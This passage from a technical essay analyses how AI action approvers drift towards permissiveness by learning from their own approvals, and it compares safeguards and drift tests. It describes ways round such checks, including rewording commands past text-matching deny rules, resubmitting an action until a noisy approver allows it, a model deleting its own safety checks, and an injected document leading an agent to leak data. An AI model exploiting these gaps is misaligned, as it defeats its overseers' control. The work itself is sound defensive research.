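Kim and colleagues tested the system on two sets of privacy decisions and one set of harmful agent tasks. In each simulation, the approver judged 50 or 60 cases a day for five or ten days and received a correction for every mistake. The researchers flipped some of the corrections at random to imitate unreliable users. The scores below are macro-F1 scores for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on separate test cases after the last day. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each label, and a perfect score is 1.

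| Method | Correct reports | 20% of reports flipped |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Retrieving similar corrected cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules only (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA without the gate | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

When the reports are accurate, the gate makes little difference, and most of LiSA's lead over broad rules alone comes from the local rules. When a fifth of the reports are wrong, the gate adds 0.063 to the score. A simpler gate that used each rule's success rate but ignored the number of cases behind it scored 0.883.

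The table also shows a drawback of turning cases into rules. When reports became unreliable, the system that only retrieved old cases lost 0.028, while the one with broad rules lost 0.079. A wrong label in a case store affects requests that resemble that case, but a general rule based on that label can affect many others.

The simulated reports are less challenging than real ones in one respect, because random flips don't reproduce the imbalance in which mistakes users report. Users notice a mistaken refusal at once because it stops their work, but they may never notice a mistaken approval. If an approver makes ten mistakes of each type, and users report eight of the refusals and one of the approvals, then eight of the nine corrections favor allowing more. LiSA's operator can set a higher threshold for rules that allow actions, but Kim and colleagues say their tests didn't establish how well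 this controls the balance of errors.

The counts behind the gate are also rougher than the formula suggests. LiSA groups all the mistakes reported in one day. A new rule that recommends "allow" starts with one supporting case for every report in the group whose corrected label is "allow", even if the report concerned something else. Six mistaken refusals on unrelated subjects, with no mistaken approvals that day, would be enough for a new permissive rule to pass the gate immediately.

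### Why the gate would not stop boundary creep

LiSA's evidence comes from people who correct the approver. A company with few reports might count the approver's own approvals as supporting cases, since it has thousands of them, but the gate's confidence would then be higher than the evidence justifies.

Suppose a draft rule allows logs to go to partners' storage, and ten past approvals agree with it. The 10% quantile is then 0.81, or 0.93 with thirty approvals. But if the approvals form a chain, only the first is an independent judgment, so s = 1 and the quantile is 0.32. Even that is too high if the first approval, like the engineer's, covered only an internal folder.

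The formula fails because it treats each supporting case as an independent test of whether the rule is right. An approver's own decision tests only whether the approver agrees with the rule, and an approver that has just read the rule usually will. Suppose the rule is right 30% of the time but the approver follows it 95% of the time. After 100 decisions, the record has 95 supporting cases and five opposing ones. The 5% quantile is about 0.90, well above LiSA's threshold, although the rule is usually wrong. More decisions would only move the quantile closer to 0.95.

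LiSA's other safeguards would not help much either. Its local rules depend on finding both labels among similar cases, so if the approver has allowed every case in a group, LiSA discards the group. Rebuilding the rules from the full record doesn't help if the record is full of the approver's own approvals.

Kim and colleagues prove that, given its counts, a rule that passes the gate has at most a 5% chance of being less accurate than the threshold. They acknowledge that later evidence depends partly on which rules the gate let through earlier, and that the proof doesn't model this feedback loop.

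The remedy is to count human judgments instead of approvals. An automated approval should add nothing to s, however many times it recurs, and one person's decision should count only once, even if several rules are based on it. A company that does this will have far fewer supporting cases and will have to send more requests to people.

### Other systems that learn

PolicyBank, built by Choi and colleagues, has a better source of labels. A trusted developer tests the agent before it goes into use and explains what it should have done. A separate model then revises the agent's interpretation of the policy for the tool involved. On airline tasks where the written policy and the required behaviour differed, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 1% of the time without this memory and 74% of the time with it. It succeeded 31% of the time when the developer reported only success or failure. An approver that records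 only approvals and denials therefore misses much of what it could learn.

Choi and colleagues also recorded a rule becoming too broad in a single revision. The airline's policy allowed refunds to insured passengers who cancelled for health or weather reasons. After a correction, the system concluded that other reasons could qualify too, and it then permitted a voluntary cancellation that it should have refused. A second correction led it to separate unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones. The system narrowed the rule because someone who knew the right answer was checking its decisions. Without that person, the next revision could have built on the mistake.

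The "right" answers in this test were benchmark labels that contradicted the benchmark's own written policy, and other researchers had treated them as errors to correct. PolicyBank learned to follow the labels over the policy. Developers want this when the policy is badly worded, but the same ability would let a series of careless approvals override a correct policy.

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns access rules from a trial period in which all the agent's actions are assumed to be legitimate. The system records which tools the agent uses, in what order and with what inputs, and generalises these into patterns. In a test on two applications, it let through two of 20 harmful or misleading requests and blocked eight of 80 legitimate ones.

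Its patterns can be far broader than the behaviour they were learned from. A pattern learned from 10 examples for a file-writing tool accepted practically any text, while one learned from 60 was much narrower. More examples of good behaviour reduced what was permitted because the system could use them to identify what the examples had in common. Even a pattern that looks narrow needs checking. Abaev and colleagues print one that is supposed to restrict an agent to certain text files in two folders, but its last alternative matches any text file whose path contains no spaces.

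AgentGuardian's limits could creep upward quickly if it were updated from its own approvals. For measurements such as processing time and output length, it learns the largest value seen in the trial period, and the test tolerated up to twice that value. If a company periodically learned new limits from whatever the system had allowed, a limit could double at every update and reach 1,024 times the original after ten. Abaev and colleagues say that operators can update the rules periodically, but they didn't test repeated updates.

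*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in letting the approver supervise itself. It stores a list of safety checks for each kind of action. One copy of a language model revises the list and adds new checks. A second copy carries out the checks and can delete any that it judges redundant, incorrect or an obstacle to a legitimate action. These updates don't use human verdicts, so if the model mistakes a dangerous action for a legitimate one, it can delete the check that would have stopped that action.

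In operating-system tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AGrail allowed about 96% of harmless actions and stopped every attempt to hijack the agent through hidden instructions. Luo and colleagues also ran the update repeatedly on a single action, starting from a list full of irrelevant checks. The list moved towards the correct checks and settled after about four rounds.

That is the closest any of these four systems comes to testing boundary creep, but it isn't a close match. The action stayed the same in every round instead of growing riskier, and the model received the same written safety criteria each time, which gave it a fixed standard to judge against.

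None of the papers on LiSA, PolicyBank, AgentGuardian and AGrail reports an experiment that feeds an approver's own approvals back to it as precedents over many rounds of new requests. A developer could run one by giving two copies of an approver the same stream of requests, letting one learn from its own decisions and the other only from human labels. The developer could then test both copies on a fixed set of forbidden actions. If the first copy allowed more of them than the second, the difference would measure how far learning from its own decisions had moved the boundary.

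## Fixed limits that successive approvals cannot move

When an approver learns from its own decisions, its changes can add up over many rounds even if each one is limited in size, so only a limit measured from a fixed point restricts the total change.

Language-model training shows the difference between limiting each step and limiting total drift. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes two controls. Proximal policy optimization, a common training method, restricts how far each update can move the model from its previous version. A separate penalty discourages the model from moving away from a fixed reference, usually the model as it was before this training. Without the penalty, the model could move any distance from the reference, given enough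 updates.

Developers usually measure the distance between two versions by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when both give every output the same probability. By this measure, the total change can be larger than the sum of the steps. Suppose each version is a bell curve of the same width, and ten updates shift it in the same direction, each with a divergence of 0.01 from the version before. The steps sum to 0.10, but the divergence between the first version and the last is 1.00, because divergence grows with the square of the shift.

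*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a strong penalty for leaving the original model, which serves as the reference, keeps the trained model close to it and possibly far from the best result. If the developer keeps replacing the reference with the latest version, the model can move all the way to the best result in small stages. Huang and colleagues recommend moving the reference because they want the model to get there, but someone who wants a boundary to stay put should keep the reference fixed.

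A penalty is weaker than a limit, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. In a constructed example from Huang and colleagues, a weak penalty for diverging from the original model has a strong effect only after the model has almost stopped producing the best answer.

In the numerical model of creep, the founding approval has a risk score of 0.10, harm begins at 0.60, and the approver allows any action that scores within 0.05 of one already approved. Under this step limit, about 400 random requests move the frontier of approved actions past 0.60.

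### Comparing requests only with founding approvals

The simplest change is to have the approver compare each request only with the founding approvals. The approver logs its own approvals but never uses them as precedents. The frontier then stops at 0.15, however many requests arrive. In the log example, the approver would compare the contractor's bucket with Monday's internal folder instead of Tuesday's bucket.

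This causes many interruptions. If requests are random, 85% of them score above 0.15 and go to a person, and more than half of those are harmless.

The safeguard also depends on the people who make founding approvals. Each founding approval extends the permitted region, and a mistaken one leaves it extended until somebody notices. If people wrongly approve a harmful action 1% of the time, the chance of at least one such mistake in 100 founding approvals is 63%. A person can also continue a chain by judging an action against the last approval instead of the rule. Asking them to cite the clause of the rule that permits the action makes this less likely.

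### Capping the number of links

A less strict version lets automated approvals serve as precedents but limits the length of the chain. The approver stores a number with each approval: zero for a founding approval, one for an approval that relied on it, and so on. With founding score f, largest step s and a cap of k links, the frontier cannot pass

f + k × s.

A cap of three links therefore stops the frontier at 0.10 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.25. Even a cap of nine links would stop it at 0.55, below the level where harm begins.

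The count requires a record of which precedent supported which approval. When a language model is given five retrieved cases, its output doesn't reliably show which of them affected its decision. The cautious solution is to take the highest count among the retrieved cases and add one, although this will use up the allowance sooner than necessary.

A cap on the number of links in a chain of precedent limits how far approvals can drift only if each link is a small change in every respect that matters. The contractor's bucket was two links from Monday's folder, so a cap of three would still have allowed the log to be sent outside the company.

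### Deciding again without precedents

An approver can also decide each request twice, in separate model calls. One call includes the past cases. The other includes the written rule, the request and whatever the user has said about this action, but no past cases. The action runs only if both calls approve it.

A separate call is necessary because telling a model to disregard precedents only partly works, as Yao and colleagues found. Showing the model only loosely related cases isn't safe either. When a request appeared beside unlabelled near-copies of a different request, DeepSeek's approval rate was about 17 percentage points lower if those copies deserved approval than if they deserved denial.

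With this safeguard, the model approves only what it would approve if it were given the rule alone. If that limit is 0.40, no chain of approvals, however long, can move past 0.40.

Some models lose useful information this way. Compared with seeing no past cases, DeepSeek's agreement with the human annotators rose 20.5 points when it saw cases whose labels matched the annotators' answer, and fell 18.6 points when the labels contradicted that answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol lose less, because correctly labelled cases found by search lowered their agreement.

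The second call also makes random errors on close cases. If a model approves a request half the time, an agent that submits it three times has an 87.5% chance of at least one approval. The approver should therefore keep a refusal in force when the agent resubmits the same action. If both calls use the same model, they also share its blind spots.

### Hard limits outside the model

A hard limit is a rule that ordinary software enforces, so the model's decisions cannot change it. In Claude Code, an organisation can put deny rules in its managed settings. Anthropic says these rules take effect before the action reaches the classifier, and nobody can override them.

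Codex's sandbox is a partial version of a fixed limit. The reviewing agent can allow an individual action to run outside the sandbox, but according to OpenAI, using the reviewer does not add writable folders, turn on network access or weaken protected paths. The next action starts inside the same limits. If an administrator sets the approval policy to "never", the agent cannot request an exception, so the sandbox becomes a hard limit.

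In the scored example, a hard limit at 0.50 stops the frontier there but doesn't prevent creep from 0.10 to 0.50, so it works best alongside another safeguard.

Rules that match the text of a command can miss the same command written differently. In an example from Anthropic, a rule requires a person's approval for any command beginning with "git push", which uploads code changes, but it misses a push written with an option between the two words. Blocking the network destination stops the push however the agent writes the command.

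Some settings are weaker limits than they look. Claude Code also has a list called "hard_deny", which a user cannot override, but its entries are ordinary sentences and the classifier still has to judge whether they apply. Exceptions override another list, "soft_deny", and a developer can add exceptions to an organisation's rules. Anthropic warns that this combination is "not a hard policy boundary". A user who writes a new "hard_deny" list without the defaults also removes the built-in rule against data exfiltration, which means sending data to outsiders without authorisation.

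Where a company stores its limits also matters. The classifier ignores auto mode rules in a project's own settings files, because otherwise a downloaded project or a build step could insert its own permissions.

Hard limits take work to maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

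### Budgets for risks that add up

Differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what published statistics reveal about any one person, includes an exact rule for adding up small risks. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in one person's record. A method M of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

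A small ε means the answer would be almost as likely without that person's record. If one answer has ε₁ and another has ε₂, the two factors multiply to e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂), so the total privacy loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂. If each answer uses 0.1 of a total budget of 1, the system answers ten questions and refuses the eleventh.

The eleventh question may be no more revealing than the first, but the system can refuse it because the budget has run out. It does not have to show that this question is worse than the previous ten, which removes much of the force of the sorites argument.

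An approver can't measure most harms as exactly, but it can count some, such as customer records sent outside the company or money spent. In the scored example, a budget of 0.20 for the frontier's total movement stops it at 0.30.

Budgets also limit the risk that accumulates across approvals, which a fixed boundary doesn't. If each approved action independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak, 1,000 such approvals have a 63% chance of causing at least one, even if the boundary never moves. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, give the example of a smoker for whom every cigarette carries the same tiny risk of cancer, but a lifetime of them is very dangerous.

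Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested a monitor that judges the combined effect of an agent's actions. In their example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Misleading text in a document causes the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and sending files is permitted, but the report contains data the user wanted to withhold.

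The monitor records which files went into each new file. Before the agent sends anything, the monitor compares this record with the user's original instruction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". For one agent, blocking both violations and unknowns cut the rate of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0% and slightly impaired harmless tasks. A third of the attack scenarios involved violations visible in the final request alone, so not all of the improvement came from tracking earlier steps. The test covered only single tasks, so it does not show whether such a monitor would stop a boundary from moving over months.

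Hossain and colleagues also tried showing this history to people. Participants approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, 32.5% when they saw the exact action, the original instruction and a log of events, and 24.2% when the screen also connected the relevant events. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance, but the results suggest that anyone making a founding approval should see the original instruction and the history, not just the next action. The median decision took 33.2 seconds with the connected display, compared with 16.3 seconds with the ordinary prompt.

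A budget needs a fixed total. One that refills every month limits monthly spending but not the total over the years. Ten agents with separate budgets can together spend ten times what the company intended.

### Expiry and renewal

Automated approvals can also expire. Suppose the approver discards them after every 100 requests and starts again from the founding approval. The frontier advances by 0.00125 per random request on average, so just before each reset it has reached about

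0.10 + 100 × 0.00125 = 0.225.

Random requests have a less than one in 100,000 chance of moving the frontier to 0.60 within one period, but ten requests that each go as far as the rule permits would move it there. Someone who steers a chain on purpose can move the frontier much faster than ordinary traffic does, so expiry should not be the only safeguard.

The starting point that the approver returns to also matters. If a nightly job adopts the current boundary as the new starting point, it uses the kind of moving reference that Huang and colleagues recommend for training. With a new starting point every 100 requests, the frontier averages 0.225, then 0.35, then 0.475, and reaches harm at the end of the fourth period.

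Claude Code has a command that removes a user's custom auto mode rules and restores the defaults. It leaves the organisation's managed rules in place. It also leaves the user's remembered command rules, which are stored elsewhere in the settings, so it does not undo every past permission.

When permissions expire often, people have to answer the same questions again and may renew the permissions without thinking. Requiring renewal only for actions that could do lasting damage reduces the number of questions.

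### Recording denials as precedents

In the numerical model, one firm denial at 0.60 made the boundary settle at 0.35 on average, because the approver followed the nearest decided case.

The approver could instead refuse any action at least as risky as the denied one, even if the new action is closer to an approved case. The risk of approved actions can then approach 0.60 but not reach it. Yao and colleagues found that just showing past denials to a model can make it more lenient, so software should make this comparison.

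Only denials by people should count. If the approver can cite its own denials as precedent, each one can support a stricter one until the approver blocks harmless work. People can also deny an action by mistake, and a mistaken denial at 0.12 would block nearly everything.

Product design can also turn denials into a reason to widen the boundary. Anthropic advises that repeated denials for the same destination usually mean the classifier lacks context, and suggests adding the destination to the trusted list. That is good advice for the company's own server, but if the destination is a contractor's bucket, following it would permanently allow actions that the classifier had been right to deny.

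### Widening the region only by an open change

A company may have good reasons to allow more. It can require that, for any widening, a named person change the written rule and state the new limit and the reason for it. In the scored example, the frontier then moves in one visible jump instead of hundreds of small steps.

A dependable limit can also make people more willing to allow a useful first step. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* describes people who would support a modest change on its own but oppose it because they fear it will lead to a larger one. An engineer who knows that one approval won't become a precedent for contractors has less reason to refuse a harmless copy to an internal folder.

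Rule changes made openly can also form a chain. NASA documented all six of its waivers for the shuttle boosters. Ten signed changes of 0.05 each would move the frontier from 0.10 to 0.60, just as ten automated approvals would. Each proposal for a change should therefore state how far the new rule would be from the original rule as well as from the current one.

### How the safeguards compare

| Safeguard | Highest score approved in the example | Evidence from approvers |
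|---|---|---|
| None: any approved case is a precedent | Passes 0.60 after about 400 random requests | Anthropic found single approvals stretched too far |
| Founding approvals only | 0.15 | Argument only |
| Cap of three links | 0.25 | Argument only |
| Second decision without precedents | Wherever the model stops when it reads the rule alone | Yao and colleagues tested single decisions with and without past cases |
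| Hard limit at 0.50 | 0.50 | In use, but with no published measure of its effect on creep |
| Budget of 0.20 for movement | 0.30 | Hossain and colleagues tested a related monitor within single tasks |
| Reset every 100 requests | 0.225 on average | Argument only |
| Human denial at 0.60 as a ceiling | Just under 0.60 | Argument only; denials shown to models had mixed effects |
| Open changes to the rule only | Wherever the current rule puts it | Argument only |

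The figures in the middle column follow from the model's assumptions, especially that one score captures everything that matters. They show which limits hold against a long series of requests, but they don't predict how a real approver would perform.

The safeguards work better in combination. A company could put hard limits on a few irreversible actions, such as sending customer data outside the company. For most other requests, it could compare each one only with founding approvals and then decide a second time without consulting precedents. In a scratch folder, where mistakes do little harm, it could allow chains and let the approvals expire.

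### Choosing the stopping point beforehand

Most of these safeguards require someone to choose a line before the requests arrive. Philosophers have debated whether choosing the line in advance is necessary since *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) described a person who faces a long series of tempting steps.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives a version in which the person wears a device that passes an electric current through the body, with settings numbered from 0 to 1,000. Each week the person may move up one setting in exchange for $10,000, but can never permanently go back. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so taking the money always seems worthwhile. At the highest settings, the pain is excruciating, and the person would rather have stayed at zero.

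Quinn proposes picking a reasonable stopping point at the start and keeping to it. The philosopher Michael Bratman supports this with an argument about regret. Someone who planned to stop at setting 25 but carries on has little reason to expect to keep to any later plan, and would probably regret the change.

Tenenbaum and Raffman disagree. A person who stops at 26 instead of 25 gets more money and no noticeable extra pain, so it is hard to see what was irrational. They think a rational person only has to stop somewhere acceptable. People often do this without a plan, for example when they stop browsing the web in time to finish a memo. On this view, a series of choices can be irrational even if no single choice is.

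That is persuasive for someone who can see the whole series. But Tenenbaum and Raffman also imagine an amnesiac self-torturer, who forgets the earlier steps and doesn't expect any more. Each decision to take the money seems reasonable, and the person still ends up in agony. An approver that starts each review with only the latest precedent is in much the same position. It has no information that a series is under way, so it can't stop in good time, and someone who knows about the series has to set the limit for it.

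Another reply is that the steps are not harmless. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest that if the person described each setting many times, the descriptions would reveal a difference. The person might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4% of the time. A developer could test an approver on two neighbouring requests in the same way. But detecting a difference this small would take about 65,000 trials of each request, so comparing the latest request with the first is far more practical.

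The writer Scott Alexander considers a harder case, in which each step also changes the person who decides. He imagines offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi might accept five such pills and plan to stop there. But after five pills he is slightly more willing to murder than when he made the plan, so he may accept five more. An approver that learns from each request has the same problem, because what it learned from the last request affects how it judges the next.

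Alexander's solution is a "Schelling fence", a line that stands out from other possible lines and that people commit in advance to defending. It is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on the same conspicuous option without communicating. "No logs leave the company" is a better fence than "no more than 40 readers" because everyone can see when someone crosses it and there is no obvious next place to move it.

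The commitment has to bind the later decision-maker. Alexander's Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A deny rule that the approver can't edit is more like Odysseus's rope, whereas a sentence in the prompt is like a resolution, which the approver can still break.

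### Objections to fixed limits

Any exact limit is arbitrary, but the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh suggests that the self-torturer could pick a stopping point at random within a safe region. A limit can work as long as it is clearly below the point where harm begins and later approvals don't move it. Lower limits block or delay more harmless requests. A 0.15 limit affects every harmless request between 0.15 and 0.60, or 45% of random requests, while a 0.50 limit affects only 10%.

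Fixed limits also become outdated, as model developers have found in training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model can come to dominate training, so that the model being trained hardly improves. The developers periodically replaced the reference with a recent version of the model. Some recent training drops the penalty, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). An approver's limits can become outdated in the same way, for example when a contractor signs a confidentiality agreement.

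Training differs from approval in that, after each reset, the developer still has a score that doesn't depend on the reference and can use it to check whether the new version is better. If that score is flawed, the penalty only limits the damage. An approver's own record contains no independent score, so limits should be updated by somebody who can check the results of past actions and knows what the company now wants.

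Strict limits can also drive people to switch approval off. Trębacz and colleagues report that some Codex users do this by moving to Full Access mode. They don't say how many, and they were introducing a product meant to reduce the frustration behind it. Still, the risk is serious, because limits have no effect once users switch them off.

Asking people to review too many requests can also weaken the founding approvals that serve as the anchor, because approval fatigue would affect those too. In the scored example, comparing requests only with founding approvals would send about 340 of 400 random requests to a person.

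A deliberate founding approval can reduce the number of questions more safely. If a responsible person reads the rule and approves an action at 0.30, the ceiling moves to 0.35 and a fifth of random requests no longer need a question. The approver can also refuse and give a reason instead of asking, since the agent can often find a safer route.

If the approver reads the written rule afresh each time, errors in interpreting it don't build on one another. This answers the last objection, that the rule may be too vague to give an exact place to stop. Different readings of "sensitive data" will put the line in different places. If those readings vary around 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the most lenient of 1,000 would put the line at about 0.56 on average, and the next reading would again be centred on 0.40. If the approver instead stored an approval at 0.56 as a precedent, a single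 step of 0.05 could take the next approval into the harmful region.

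## Detecting a widened boundary and undoing it

Limits work only where somebody thought to set them, so a company also needs a way to notice when its approver has begun to allow more, and to take the extra permission back. Detecting the change and reversing it both depend on records the company must start keeping before anything goes wrong.

### Recording what each approval rested on

Current products keep better lists of denials than of approvals. This is reasonable, since denials are what interrupt people, but boundary creep consists entirely of approvals. Claude Code records each action that its classifier denies and shows which rule the action matched, but Anthropic describes no equivalent list of approvals. Codex keeps transcripts of its reviews, and someone could extract the approvals from those, but the list that OpenAI offers users covers recent denials.

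An approver that uses precedent should log the following for every approval.

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The exact action, with hashes of the scripts and files it used | The same command may do something different later |
| The value of each factor, and how the approver checked it | Finds every approval that relied on a wrong value |
| The person or model that decided, with the versions of the model, prompt and written rule | Separates the effect of precedents from that of a new model |
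| Every earlier case the approver saw | Any of them may have affected the decision |
| The clause or precedent given as the reason | Shows when the basis for comparison changes |
| The founding approvals at the start of the chain | Allows a direct comparison with them |
| What the action did, and any later incident | Shows what there is to undo, and warns against reusing the case, as a recall should for a medical device |

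From these records, a developer can draw the approvals as a graph, with an arrow from each case to the later approvals it supported. Two measurements are worth watching: the number of links between an approval and its founding approval, and the distance between the two actions when compared directly. That distance is the difference between their risk scores or, if the system uses factors instead, the number of factors on which the new action is weaker.

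The contractor's bucket was only two links from Monday's internal folder, but its access was less strictly limited to employees. Daily copies to Monday's folder could form a chain of 200 links after a year and still be at a distance of zero. Growing distance is the direct sign of a moving boundary. A long chain at zero distance is mostly harmless, although it gives unrecorded factors more chances to change.

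The largest distance is a better indicator of a widened boundary than the average distance. In the numerical model of creep, random requests raise the average approved score only half as fast as the highest approved score, because the approver keeps approving many safe actions.

To find out which precedents mattered, a developer can take a sample of approvals, remove one precedent from each, and rerun the approver several times on each request. If it still approves a request nearly every time, the approval didn't depend on the removed precedent.

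### Why a 99% approval rate hides creep

Most companies will already have an overall approval rate. Trębacz and colleagues track it in production, along with the share of actions that need review, the delay, user overrides and the commands the reviewer flags most often. These figures help find friction, but boundary creep barely changes them.

Suppose an approver reviews 10,000 requests, of which 100 deserve denial, and it approves all the others. If it wrongly approves 5% of the bad ones, its overall approval rate is 99.05%. If it later approves 10% of them, the rate is 99.10%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 450,000 requests in each period. Even if the approver stopped denying anything, the rate would rise by less than one percentage point, and a small change in the mix of requests could hide that. A developer has to measure the approval of bad requests separately, and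 real traffic contains too few of them for that.

### Putting a fixed test set to the approver

A fixed test set supplies the missing bad requests. It should contain both cases that the written rule forbids and cases it allows, since an approver could pass a set of forbidden cases by denying everything. Some forbidden cases should lie just outside the rule. In the numerical model, where harm begins at 0.60, a test set whose forbidden cases all scored 0.90 would give perfect results until the frontier reached 0.85.

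Each case also needs a fixed environment, so that an approver that can open files finds the same files every time. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes abandoning a planned comparison because one side altered the code repository before the test and the other did not, even though the task had the same name.

Each time, the developer should run the set twice, once with the live case store and once with a store holding only founding approvals. If approvals of forbidden cases rise in both runs, something other than the precedents has changed, such as the model or the prompt. If they rise only with the live store, the accumulated precedents are the likely cause. The approver must never store its test decisions, or the test will create precedents.

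### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the approver now allows 5% of the forbidden cases, and the developer wants to know if that rises to 10%. For two runs on separate samples, the number of cases in each run is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is 0.05 and p₂ is 0.10. The figure 1.645 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% in a test that looks only for a rise, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The result is 6.18 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 340 forbidden cases per run.

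Reusing the same cases can reduce this number. Some requests are harder to judge than others, and with separate samples, one run may happen to get more of the hard ones. With the same cases, the difficulty cancels out. Jarmak writes the variance of the average difference between two sets of scores x and y as

[s²ₓ + s²ᵧ − 2 Cov(x, y)] / n,

so the more closely the two runs agree case by case, the smaller the uncertainty.

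For yes-or-no decisions, McNemar's test uses only the cases whose answer changed. It compares the number that went from "deny" to "approve" with the number that went the other way.

| Cases in the second run | Newly approved | Newly denied | Forbidden cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate sample | – | – | about 340 |
| The same cases, with some chance changes | 8% | 3% | about 270 |
| The same cases, with no chance changes | 5% | 0% | about 135 |

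The saving disappears if the approver's answers vary so much that its two runs have little in common. Repeating each case several times reduces this noise. In one of Jarmak's evaluations, one configuration led another by 0.054 after a single run and by 0.0035 after three.

While building Cursor's classifier, Gomes and McPeak looked for cases that it decided inconsistently. When it allowed the same case six times and blocked it four times, the policy or the prompt usually left something unclear. A developer who records the approval rate for each case can also see the rate rise from one in ten to four in ten before the classifier starts approving that case most of the time.

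Developers should compare each run with the first run as well as the previous one, because comparing only neighbouring months repeats the approver's mistake of overlooking small changes that add up. If wrongful approvals rise by half a percentage point a month, detecting a single month's rise would take about 25,000 cases. After ten months the rise totals five points, which 340 cases can detect.

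### Testing again and again without false alarms

Testing on a schedule makes a false alarm more likely, because each test can produce one. If each of twelve independent monthly tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tried the common practice of repeating a standard test after every new observation, using data in which nothing changed. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

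Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. For the approver, a simple version starts with a score of 1. Each time, software draws a forbidden case at random from the fixed set. If the approver allows it, the score doubles. If the approver denies it, the score is multiplied by 18/19. When the true approval rate is 5%, the average multiplier is

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 18/19 = 1,

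so the score has no tendency to grow. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 to one in 20, however often somebody looks. If the approval rate is 10% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 160 decisions on average.

This version needs an accurate starting rate. A long quiet period also lowers the score, which delays a later alarm. Li reduces the delay by basing the size of each bet on the results so far.

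### When the test or the judge changes

The people who label test cases also change their standards. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine developers grade a language model's output and found what they call criteria drift. Two participants had a rule that every item the model extracted should be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke the rule, both wanted to require this of only *most* items. Their standard had moved towards the model's behaviour. An approver's owner should worry that the same could happen to reviewers who spend all day looking at its decisions.

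Some revisions are improvements. Participants also added criteria when they met kinds of bad output they hadn't foreseen, and Shankar and colleagues think developers need to see outputs to work out what they want. Policies change too, which is why Cursor's developers had to relabel their test data. A company that relabels its data should keep the old labels and test the approver against both sets. Otherwise the relabelling could hide earlier movement of the boundary.

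The agency that runs the national assessment of US pupils checks whether grading has shifted by having current scorers rescore answers from an earlier assessment and comparing the two sets of scores.

NCES, the statistics agency that runs the assessment, expects agreement across years on short questions to stay within 8% of the agreement between scorers in the earlier year, and larger gaps prompt an investigation. Scoring can stay consistent over time when the marking guide is clear. The TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center's *TIMSS 2019 Trend Scoring Reliability for Human Scored Items* reports an average exact agreement of 97% for fourth-grade mathematics in an international test. NCES accepts 60% agreement for a complex writing task, and many approval rules are more like the writing task.

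A company may instead use a second model to judge a sample of the approver's decisions. If the judge flags more bad approvals, either the approver or the judge may have changed, because model providers sometimes update a model without notice. Li's main contribution is a way to tell the two apart. People grade a fixed set of items once, and the current judge rescores them at regular intervals. Changes in the approver cannot affect those items, so a shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones must come from the judge. If the alarm on the sampled decisions sounds first, the method allows some time for the alarm on the fixed set to follow before attributing the change to the approver.

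Li tested this on ratings of assistant answers and of summaries. When a newer, slightly more lenient model silently replaced the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on the answers and 50 of 60 on the summaries, and never attributed it to the product. These results required 200 human-graded items, with one rescored for every five new items. With 50 items and one rescored for every twenty, the method detected the change in only 7% of runs. A stricter prompt was harder to identify, because the lower scores it produces also make the product look worse. With the longest waiting time, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the answers and in every run on the summaries.

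For boundary creep, a lenient judge is more dangerous than a strict one. It passes the approver's bad decisions, so the audit finds no more errors than before while both models become more permissive. Li's check on the fixed items tests for shifts in both directions and could reveal this. The check is weaker when the judge has changed on only one kind of request, and its results are misleading if the human grades have become outdated.

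The judge may also have been too lenient from the start. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested how well 14 models could check other models' feedback on 366 faulty programs. Most accepted more than 96% of the good feedback but rejected less than 25% of the bad feedback. Newer models may do better, but before relying on a judge, a developer should measure how many known bad approvals it catches.

### Telling creep from justified change

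If the test shows that the approver now allows more copies to go to the contractor, people have to decide whether the company's wishes have changed too, because the logs alone can't show that.

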